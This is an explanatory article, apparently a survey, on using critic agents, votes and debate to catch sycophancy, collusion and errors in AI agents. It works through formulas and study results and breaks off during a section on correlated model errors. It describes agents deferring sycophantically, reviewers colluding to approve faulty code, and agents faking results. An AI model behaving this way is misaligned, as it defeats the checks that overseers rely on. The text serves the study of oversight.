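# Using critics, votes and debate to detect sycophancy, collusion and errors in AI agents

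## The three failures and the arrangements meant to catch them

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running programs, editing files and sending messages, to complete a task. Agents can produce work faster than people can read it, so developers increasingly have other AI systems check it. One agent may review another's work, several agents may answer the same question and vote, or two agents may argue in front of a judge. This practice has gone furthest in software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that by October 2025 OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company.

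Research on such checks deals with three main failures: sycophancy, collusion and unreliability. One imaginary case illustrates all three. An online shop asks a coding agent to stop its payment system from charging customers twice. The agent writes a change that normally works but still charges customers twice if the connection drops during a payment. A second agent, the reviewer, reads the change before it goes live.

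### Sycophancy, collusion and unreliability

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user or another agent because they hold a view, not because the evidence supports it. Suppose a developer at the shop says the fault must be in the discount code, and the coding agent rewrites that code although the logs point to the payment step. In programming, the harm is an edit that someone then has to review and maintain. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found coding agents changing code that was already sound, and resuming edits when prompted further, even after recognising that the work was complete.

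Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy requires a false statement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) attributes the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who describe sycophancy as a model's tendency to match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) makes this easy to score by counting agreement as sycophantic when the user's claim is false (18 − 12 = 5) and genuine when it is true (18 − 12 = 6). But if a model would echo any number, its agreement is still scored as genuine whenever the user happens to be right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error. It counts affirming the user as sycophantic when this displaces the model's own judgment, which excludes politeness and changes of mind in response to new evidence.

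The usual test fits the broader definition better. An experimenter keeps the question fixed, varies the user's stated view, and checks whether the model's judgment changes. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes this as the standard method for measuring "substantive" sycophancy. It distinguishes this from "social" sycophancy, which covers excessive praise and validation and can leave the model's judgment unchanged. The substantive kind matters more for checking work, because a reviewer that opens with a compliment can still report the bug.

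Agents can defer to each other in the same way. For example, the reviewer might spot the dropped-connection problem, then withdraw the objection without checking when the coding agent confidently replies that the payment provider handles it. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned role. A sycophantic debater gives up a correct answer to match a wrong one, and a sycophantic judge echoes a polished or confident response that contains substantive errors.

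Collusion is coordination between agents, for their own or a shared end, against the purpose of the system they work in. If the shop scores both of its agents on how many tasks they close, they might settle between them that the reviewer will approve every change quickly, whatever state it is in. Here the reviewer may know perfectly well that the change is faulty. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, a framework for auditing groups of agents, give a formal version. Let F(x) measure how well the agents' joint actions x serve the system's intended goal. A coalition of two or more agents is Δ-collusive if

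F(x\*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ, for some Δ > 0,

where x\* is, in practice, the outcome of normal operation and x̃ is the outcome when the coalition makes its own choices and everyone else keeps to a baseline. The formula turns collusion into a measurable loss. Two careless agents could cause the same loss, though, so an auditor also needs evidence that they coordinated, and Nakamura and colleagues examine the agents' conversations alongside their actions for that reason among others.

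Unreliability covers errors, results that vary between runs, and confidence that does not match accuracy, all unintended. The shop's reviewer might approve a payment change on one run and reject the same change on another. Or it might report 95% confidence in verdicts that are right 70% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability more narrowly, as separate from success rate, and divides it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and limits on how bad a failure can be. The paper argues that an agent that always fails the same tasks is preferable to one that fails equally often but at random, because people can plan around consistent failures.

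### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

Two reviewers whose honest mistakes are independent will often disagree. If each is wrong on a fifth of yes-or-no questions, they disagree on 32% of them and are both wrong on only 4%. Disagreement is therefore a simple way to find answers that need checking, although it does not show which reviewer is wrong.

Sycophancy and collusion remove that warning. A sycophantic reviewer objects at first, then drops the objection after hearing from the other side, without any new evidence or arguments. Comparing answers before and after the agents talk can therefore expose it. Yao and colleagues measure something close to this, which they call "disagreement collapse". They count discussions that began with at least one agent holding the right answer and at least one dissenting, and did not end with every agent right. The measure is slightly too broad for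 detecting sycophancy, because it also counts discussions in which the agents still disagreed at the end. Colluding agents may leave no such pattern, because the reviewer can approve at first reading without ever objecting. The evidence then has to come from messages between the agents or from results worse than honest work would have produced.

The contrast between honest disagreement and suspicious agreement has one large exception. Different models often get the same items wrong more often than chance would predict, a pattern known as correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five openly available models and had each pick the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

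n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 3.5 for these ten. (The figure describes how much independent evidence the votes carry; it does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.) Better models did not cure the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict.

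*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlapped more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In the newer study, the frontier judges' errors overlapped about as much across companies as within one, so adding a second supplier may provide less independence than it appears to. In the shop's case, three excellent reviewers might all approve the payment change because none of them checks for a dropped connection.

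### Critics, votes and two kinds of debate

A critic is an AI agent assigned to find faults in another agent's answer or actions. It receives the task and the work, and returns objections, usually with a verdict. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewing agent gets the original request, a statement of the problem, the proposed code and any earlier exchange. It lists the bugs it finds and either approves the change or asks for revisions. Another agent then criticises the review, checking whether the reported bugs are real and whether the reviewer missed any.

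Who decides after that depends on the system. In OpenAI's code review, the change's author decides, and Trębacz and colleagues found that authors respond to 52.7% of comments with a code change. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later OpenAI tool in which a separate agent takes the user's place and approves or denies a coding agent's attempts to act outside its restricted environment. A person may still catch a problem that an advisory critic misses, but has no such chance when the critic makes the final decision.

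In a vote, several agents, often copies of one model, answer the same question separately. A fixed rule then decides the outcome from the tally, commonly by simple majority, though a system can require three quarters or more. If four of five reviewers approved the payment change and one rejected it, the change would go through. The reviewer who rejected it may have been the only one to test a dropped connection, but the tally doesn't include the reviewers' reasons.

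The word "debate" refers to two procedures that share little besides argument. In peer debate, usually called multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote or agree, with no outside judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, mostly with three copies of a model and two rounds. In one example, an arithmetic problem about a treasure chest, an agent first answers 225 gems, changes its answer to 560 after reading another agent's working for 595, and reaches the correct 595 a round later. The procedure succeeds when agents yield to better reasoning, but Du and colleagues noticed that their agents were rather "agreeable" in general, so they could also yield to an agent that is wrong.

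In judged debate, two agents argue against each other before a judge, a person or model that takes in the question and the agents' statements and decides which agent is right. The judge is often weaker than the agents. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the procedure as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Each agent gains only if the other loses, so neither has a reason to agree with the other. Some later versions relax this opposition. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), for example, the critic may agree with the answer under review. Even these versions keep a judge who takes no part in the argument. That is the surest way to tell judged debate from peer debate, and a result about one is poor evidence about the other.

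Judged debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one agent argues to the judge unopposed. Some experiments made the consultant defend an assigned answer, even one it would not have given, which can artificially weaken consultancy and make debate look better. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, so that the main remaining difference from debate is the missing critic.

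### The assumption that checking is easier

All of these arrangements assume to some degree that checking an answer is easier than producing it. A plain vote depends on this least, because voters who each solve the problem afresh are compared for agreement and don't check one another's answers. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states the assumption explicitly and limits it to "many tasks". It gives yes-or-no questions as an exception, since judging the answer "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer oneself. Checking becomes easier again if the answer comes with an explanation, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. A reviewer's approval or rejection is also a yes-or-no answer, so a supervisor has something to examine only if the reviewer gives a reason for approving the payment change.

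Code review offers some support for the idea that checking can take less work than writing. Writing a correct change can require a wide search, but a single failing case may be enough to refute one. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. However, the test included only bugs that people had already identified, and as the budget shrank, the reviewer's performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The writer and reviewer were also the same underlying model, which could matter a good deal. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models often favour solutions resembling their own reasoning, and that a checker from another model family often helps more than self-checking.

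The evidence on how well models can check facts is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they could recognise a correct statement before they could produce it. But when further training replaced a fact with a new one, the models gave the new answer and still accepted the old one. A checker that still accepts old facts will pass outdated answers even without social pressure.

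The Qwen Team (2026), a group of model developers, dissents most sharply in *The Verification Horizon*, arguing that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than producing one. A plausible solution is now easy to produce, but it is hard to establish that it does what the user wanted, because users rarely spell out everything they want and a test suite captures only some of it. The objection is strong for open-ended work and weaker where a single counterexample, such as a double charge, proves the solution wrong.

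This assumption is only about ability. A sycophantic or colluding reviewer may be able to find the fault and still approve the change. Judged debate sets the agents against each other to give them a motive to report faults, but *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that this assumes one of them argues for the correct answer.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge rules on 100 answers, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. A critic that gives verdicts is scored the same way.

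| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, which here is (55 + 20) / 100, or 75%. The false acceptance rate, also called the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge passes as right. Here it is 20 / 40, or 50%, so the judge catches wrong answers no more often than a coin flip would.

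Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, giving both equal weight. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (for "correct" verdicts, the share that are deserved) and recall (the share of right answers that receive one). For "correct" verdicts, precision is 55/75 and recall is 55/60, so F1 is 0.81. For "incorrect" verdicts, precision is 20/25 and recall is 20/40, so F1 is 0.62. Macro-F1 is therefore about 0.72, and the gap between the two scores shows that the judge is weaker at handling wrong answers.

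The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the verdicts track the truth, with 0 for chance:

MCC = (55 × 20 − 20 × 5) / √(75 × 25 × 60 × 40) ≈ 0.47.

So the verdicts carry real information, though much less than "75% accurate" might suggest.

A judge that passed everything would reach 60% accuracy on these answers, but its macro-F1 would be 0.375 and its MCC, by convention, 0. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1 for this reason, since consultancy tends to push judges towards agreeing with whatever they hear. Davidson and colleagues similarly subtract the score a judge would get by always giving the more likely verdict. If one statement in ten is false, for example, a checker has to beat 90% accuracy to be of any use.

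Accuracy can also hide which kind of error a judge tends to make. A stricter judge that passed 40 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones would again be 75% accurate, but with a false acceptance rate of 12.5%. Real checkers differ by about this much. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites one language model that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on a set of mathematics problems, and a specialised model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers in its test but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Which error does more harm depends on the use. In training, a false acceptance rewards a model for faulty work, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. For a reviewer that people use every day, false rejections may be worse, because engineers learn to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms.

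Of these scores, only the false acceptance rate does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose the original judge grades 100 answers, 90 of them right, and passes right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Its accuracy rises to 87.5%, while its macro-F1 falls to about 0.69 and its MCC to 0.38. It still passes half of the wrong answers.

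## A critic agent that reviews another agent's work

Early AI critics wrote for human readers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who read these critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues did the same for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained their critic, CriticGPT, by reinforcement learning. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT did alone. In many of today's review loops, the critique goes straight to another agent, so nobody removes the false reports before the agent acts on them.

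### One review cycle

In the online shop's case, the cycle begins when the coding agent submits its payment change. The system's designer has already decided what the reviewer will see. If the reviewer sees only the finished code, it has to work out what happens when a connection drops. A full record of the agent's actions would also show whether the agent ever tried that case, and a test result could show a customer being charged twice. But a full record takes longer to read and exposes the reviewer to the same reasoning that misled the coding agent. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends separate contexts for the agent that does the work and the agent that checks it, because a model that grades its own work can give itself higher scores while the quality stalls.

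The reviewer can accept the change, ask for a revision, or escalate to a person. Escalation makes sense when another draft would not solve the problem, such as when the request is unclear or two critics make incompatible demands.

If the reviewer asks for a revision, the coding agent gets its work back with the objections. It may fix a real error, replace one error with another, return the work unchanged, or break something that worked. Only fixing an error or breaking something that worked changes the number of correct answers.

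The loop also needs a rule for stopping. It can end when the reviewer accepts the work, but that may never happen, so designers add a limit on rounds or spending and a check for lack of progress. Macedo lists five ways to end: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, and out of budget. An error or an exhausted budget should never count as success. If the shop allows two revisions and the reviewer rejects both, the payment change must not go live just because the review has ended. Of the fifty published loops for coding agents that Macedo read, 74% named their end states. The loops came from one public catalogue, and Macedo did not test whether those that named their end states worked better.

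### When review raises accuracy

Whether a cycle helps depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it spoils. Let a be the agent's accuracy before review. The critic rejects a share s of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones. The agent repairs a share r of the rejected wrong answers and spoils a share b of the rejected right ones. The change in accuracy is then

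(1 − a)·s·r − a·f·b.

In this example, the critic rejects 60% of wrong answers (s = 0.6) and 15% of right ones (f = 0.15). The agent repairs 40% of the rejected wrong answers (r = 0.4) and spoils 50% of the rejected right ones (b = 0.5). If the agent starts at 80% accuracy, 1,000 answers include 200 wrong ones. The critic rejects 120 of these, and the agent repairs 48. The critic also rejects 120 of the 800 right answers, and the agent spoils 60, so accuracy falls by 1.2 points. If the agent starts at 50% accuracy, it repairs 120 answers and spoils about 38, so accuracy rises by about 8 points.

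Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

a\* = s·r / (s·r + f·b),

or about 76% here. A critic that helped last year's agent can therefore harm this year's better one without getting any worse itself, because there are fewer wrong answers left to repair and more right ones to spoil.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses an equivalent pair of rates for a model that revises its own answers: the chance that a right answer stays right, which is 1 − f·b in the notation above, and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, which is s·r. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends this to repeated rounds. If the two rates stay constant from round to round, as the paper reports they roughly do, accuracy approaches the break-even value, which is 76% with the figures above. An agent that starts at 50% reaches 58% after one round and 64% after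 two, while an agent that starts at 80% falls to 78.8% and then 78.0%. Later rounds use about as much compute as the first but change accuracy less, which is a good reason to set a low limit on rounds.

### How the choice of reviewer matters

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a small experiment from which the four rates can be calculated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers: the same model, a mid-sized model from another developer (gpt-oss-20b), and a small model (Llama-3.1-8B) that could solve almost none of the problems itself. After a rejection, Gemini revised its answer once.

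| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Repaired | Right answers rejected | Spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 9 | 18 of 52 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 12 | 1 of 52 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 52% |

The same-model reviewer found the most errors but helped less than gpt-oss-20b, whose 12-point gain was the only statistically significant one. About 30% of the same-model reviewer's rejections were of correct answers, compared with one in 28 for gpt-oss-20b.

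The small number of spoiled answers in the first row also understates the harm this reviewer could do to a more compliant agent. The solving model ignored 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections. In the other three cases, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. If it had changed its answer all 18 times with the same result, accuracy would have dropped to 43%.

In Tanveer's transcripts, the same-model reviewer invented objections. It rejected a correct answer of 17 by citing an irrelevant theorem about circles, and the solving model changed the answer to 7. The small model gave empty endorsements. It restated a wrong solution in polished language and approved the answer 6, when the correct answer was 133. Tanveer chose these examples for their clarity, so they don't show how common each mistake is, but they illustrate why a fluent review is weak evidence that the reviewer checked the work. A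 record of near-total approval, like the small model's, also can't show whether a reviewer missed the faults, deferred to the other agent, or chose to protect it.

Three reviewers are too few to support the title's claim about capability. They differed in developer as well as ability, and the one that rejected most was also the only one reviewing its own model's work. The 6-point gap between the two better reviewers could easily be chance (p = 0.238). A usage limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which were counted as acceptances. Tanveer points out that this could only lower the share of wrong answers the model rejected, but the cutoffs may also have hidden some mistaken rejections.

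Tanveer concludes that the precision of a reviewer's rejections should matter more than how many errors it finds. But a precise review does little good if the agent does not act on it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of team on 4,181 competition problems, using the same model in every role. One was a pipeline with a planner, a solver and a reviewer. The other was a peer debate in which three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The pipeline reviewer's warnings were correct 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for warnings in the debate. However, valid criticisms changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the debate. The pipeline's final accuracy was also lower, at 85.2% compared with 89.2%.

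The two teams differed in more than how criticism reached the solver, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of that difference. Yang and colleagues therefore varied the pipeline alone. Forcing the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy, but placing the criticism directly in the solver's working context closed part of the gap. A single agent that was allowed to retry reached 78.8% with about 48,000 tokens per problem, while the pipeline used about 400,000 and the peer debate 616,000. All three could submit again after an evaluator told them an answer was wrong, which a deployed agent often can't do.

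Even an agent that acts on criticism often gets the repair wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that 53% to 94% of changed answers were still wrong across 14 combinations of model, task and method. The paper tested peer debate and self-correction without a separate critic, but Tanveer's figures are similar, with 50% of changed answers wrong after review by gpt-oss-20b and 74% after self-review. Most of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so they wasted computation and kept r small but did not lower accuracy.

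### Predicting failure and preventing it

A critic can also intervene while an agent is still working, which may keep an early mistake from ruining a long run. Such critics usually estimate at each step the probability that the run will fail, and researchers score them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of failing cases flagged against the share of successful cases wrongly flagged, as the alarm threshold changes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing case gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

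Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic that reached an AUROC of 0.94 and then let it interrupt three agents. When the critic's estimate of the chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interruptions. The tasks were multi-step questions (HotPotQA), general assistant work (GAIA) and a simulated household (ALFWorld). The table gives success rates without the critic and with the best of four versions of the intervention.

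| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Picking the best version overstates the critic's benefit, and even then the critic helped only in the household simulation, where the agents nearly always failed anyway. On HotPotQA, the same critic barely changed GLM-4.7's score and lowered MiniMax-M2.1's by more than 25 points.

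On HotPotQA, all the observed damage came from interruptions at the very start of a run, when the agent was about to succeed. An interrupted agent often dropped a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which set off more interruptions. Vasudev and colleagues also interrupted Qwen-3-8B at random, at the same rate as the critic. It succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 51% with the critic at the standard threshold and 57% alone, so most of the harm came from the interruptions themselves. Even a critic that interrupted only the runs that were going to fail would have added only 4 to 8 points. Letting the agent finish two runs and always picking the better one would have added about 7 to 11 points according to the paper's results table, though its text gives 11 to 17.

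Vasudev and colleagues use the earlier formula with the rates merged. If p is the failure rate without the critic, R the share of failures that intervention rescues (s·r above) and D the share of successes it disrupts (f·b), the change in success is p·R − (1 − p)·D. Intervention helps when p is greater than D / (R + D). They suggest estimating these rates on a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before turning a critic on. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, and intervention rescued about 12% of failures and disrupted about 56% of successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, so the pilot predicted a gain, and the full test on 202 tasks showed a gain of 2.8 points. The method is sensible and requires few tasks, but its estimates can be unreliable because an agent that succeeds on about five tasks in fifty provides very few successes from which to estimate disruption.

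The AUROC may also overstate how useful a critic is. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) points out that a critic of coding agents can score well by recognising hard tasks or weak models. If agents nearly always fail one task and nearly always succeed at another, a critic that flags every run of the hard task will have a high AUROC. Yet it cannot tell a run that has gone wrong from a sound run of the same task, which is necessary for deciding when to interrupt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore separates comparisons between runs of the same model on the same task from comparisons across tasks and models. The problem could affect the 0.94 figure, since Vasudev and colleagues set aside only 21 tasks for testing. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* also proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes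 the failure, compared with other actions given the same number of attempts.

### Teams of rivals and committees of critics

Some systems use several critics and let each one block work. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe one that their company, Isotopes AI, built for financial analysis. A planner writes down the conditions for success before work starts, and the user approves the plan. Other agents write and run the code. Separate critics for code, charts and the final output then check the results against those conditions. A veto from any critic sends the work back to the same team, and repeated vetoes bring in the user. The critics use models from different suppliers than the agents whose work they check, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

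The paper covers 522 customer sessions. In 130 the work passed at the first attempt, in 351 it passed after critics had sent it back, and in 41 the user rejected it. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report this as a 92.1% success rate and say the critics cut a 75% error rate to 7.9%. The sessions do not support that description, because the 75% counts every session in which a critic stepped in or the user objected, and nobody checked whether the rejected work was wrong. A critic that sent back sound work at random would raise both the apparent error rate and the number of errors "caught". Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false rejections. They also treat a user's approval as proof of success, although users can miss errors.

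A smaller test, an invoice-matching task with a $40 discrepancy, did have a known answer. A single agent was right in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20. This result is encouraging, but it comes from few trials on one task, and the full system differed from the single agent in many ways besides having critics. When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked the single agent to verify five of its correct answers, it abandoned three, much as Tanveer's self-reviewer rejected right answers.

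Critics can also decide jointly. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates materials atom by atom and includes a committee of two GPT-5 critics. Each critic reads the full record of a subtask and votes to pass it, raise a concern, reject it, or report it as malicious, meaning that the agent knows it has failed and is faking results. One malicious vote fails the subtask. One rejection, or a concern from more than half the members (here, both), sends the work back with a summary of the objections. If the agent doesn't satisfy the committee within two rounds, the subtask fails.

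Park and colleagues measured how often the agent's simulation scripts met a fixed list of requirements. Adding the committee raised the pass rate from 72% to 95% on a heat-conduction task and from 19% to 34% on a harder copper-deposition task. It also reduced what they call silent errors, where a simulation finishes with a plausible but wrong result. In a longer workflow that ended by measuring how fast lithium ions move, the share of runs that reached the last stage and failed with a believable number fell from 17.8% to 7.5%.

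This is better evidence than the count of customer sessions, because a separate check determined whether each script was right, and human experts agreed with that check on all 50 scripts they examined. But the comparison was between a committee and no critic, so it doesn't show what the second member added. The critics also used GPT-5, a stronger model than the GPT-5-mini agent writing the scripts, and rejected work got further attempts. Some of the gain may have come from the better model or the extra attempts.

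### Reading the work and running it

A critic that can run tests can see what the work does in the cases they cover, while one that only reads the work has to predict this. Macedo ranks checks by rigour on this basis, placing assertions and program exit codes at the top and a model's opinion well below them, and warns against treating that opinion as a test. In Macedo's sample, 70% of loops relied mainly on automatic checks of fixed conditions or rules, and 22% on a model's judgment.

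The two methods catch different faults. In the materials system, a trial run of each script caught syntax errors before submission, so none of the submitted scripts contained any. A trial run could not reveal that a script lacked an option needed to calculate heat flow correctly, because the simulation would still finish and print numbers. The critics found that omission by comparing the script with the software's documentation.

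How much running tests helps depends on how good the tests are. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gave a coding agent automatically written tests for real software bugs and compared its success with and without them. Such a test is usually required to fail on the broken program and pass on the correct repair. Tests that met this standard and also rejected most of the plausible but wrong repairs raised the agent's success from 67.3% to 75.8%. Laxer tests that met the standard left it at 69.5%. Tests that failed the standard because they rejected the correct repair lowered success from 44.5% to 40.9%. In the shop's case, a lax test might replay only the order from the customer's complaint, and a change that blocked that one order would pass. The experiment did not compare a critic that runs tests with one that only reads, but it suggests that a critic running a poor test may do no better than one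 that runs nothing.

Who writes the test matters too. When one agent wrote both the repair and its test, both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, nearly twice the 10.6% expected if the errors were independent. The agent carried the same misunderstanding of the bug into both, and stopped once its own test passed. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* reduced the problem by having the agent write the test before attempting any repair, then strengthening the test against deliberately faulty versions of the repair. The agent solved 8 percentage points more of the bugs than with the usual method of writing the test and repair together. Before the coding agent proposes a change, the shop could similarly have someone turn the complaint into a test that cuts the connection during payment.

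## Voting among agents, with and without discussion

A single critic can be wrong, so the online shop might ask five reviewers about the payment change and follow the majority. The main argument for this is the jury theorem, which goes back to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. The theorem assumes that every voter has the same chance p of being right on a yes-or-no question and that the voters' errors are independent. If p is above 50%, the majority of an odd-numbered group is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below 50%, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches zero as the group grows.

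### A vote of five

Let each of five agents be right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837.

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote raises accuracy to 83.7%. If they instead share one answer in half of all cases and err independently in the other half, each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right in only 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.837 of cases, or about 77%. Adding more agents could not raise this above 85%, because the shared answers would still be right only 70% of the time.

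| Vote | Independent: how often | Independent: majority wrong | Half shared: how often | Half shared: majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17% | 1.4% | 59% | 26% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 7.3% | 19% | 7.3% |
| 3–2 | 44% | 30% | 22% | 30% |

In both situations, disagreement shows an overseer that at least one agent is wrong, and the closer the vote, the less the majority deserves trust. A 3–2 vote, for example, is no more reliable than a single agent.

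The meaning of agreement depends on how the agents came to agree. A unanimous vote of independent agents is wrong about once in 70 cases. With shared answers it is wrong about once in four, which makes it less reliable than a 4–1 vote. In this example a lone dissenter proves that the agents were not all repeating a shared answer. (In a real group, four agents might share a mistake that the fifth avoids, so a 4–1 vote would not be quite so reassuring.)

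An overseer who knows the agents' usual accuracy can at least notice when they agree too often. Five independent agents at 70% would be unanimous in 17% of cases, so a rate of 59% suggests that their answers are linked. The reason may be that some questions are easier than others, which can also make a vote less accurate. Suppose the agents are right 99% of the time on easy questions and 41% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average is still 70%. The majority gets nearly all the easy questions right but only 33% of the hard ones, for a total of 67%, slightly worse than one agent. The jury theorem requires p to be above 50% on each question, and a good average does not guarantee that.

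The condition is less strict when there are more than two possible answers, because wrong votes can scatter. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that the right answer needs only to be the most likely one. Let K be the number of options, N the number of agents and Δ the lead of the right answer over the most popular wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², the chance that the vote picks the right answer is at least

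1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

If each agent chooses among four options, picking the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, this bound applies only to groups of more than 100 agents. It establishes the principle but guarantees nothing about a vote among five agents, for which Choi and colleagues prove a separate result.

Their bound also assumes that the answers are independent. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive a limit on the error rate of K/(N\*Δ²), which allows for correlation ρ between answers. N\* is the effective number of voters, calculated with the earlier formula for judges. In the half-shared example, ρ is 0.5, so five agents count as 1.7 voters and even a thousand count as fewer than two. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, since the errors of the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested were slightly more correlated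 than that.

### How alike models' errors are

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* instead measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs did so 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated models would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, wrong answers are more likely to outvote a right one when they coincide than when they are scattered across several options.

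A shared developer explained only a little of the overlap. After allowing for accuracy, it added 6.6 percentage points to agreement on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face set. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. Agreement rose by about 5.5 points when one model in a pair was a standard deviation more accurate. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced a connection between them.

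Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

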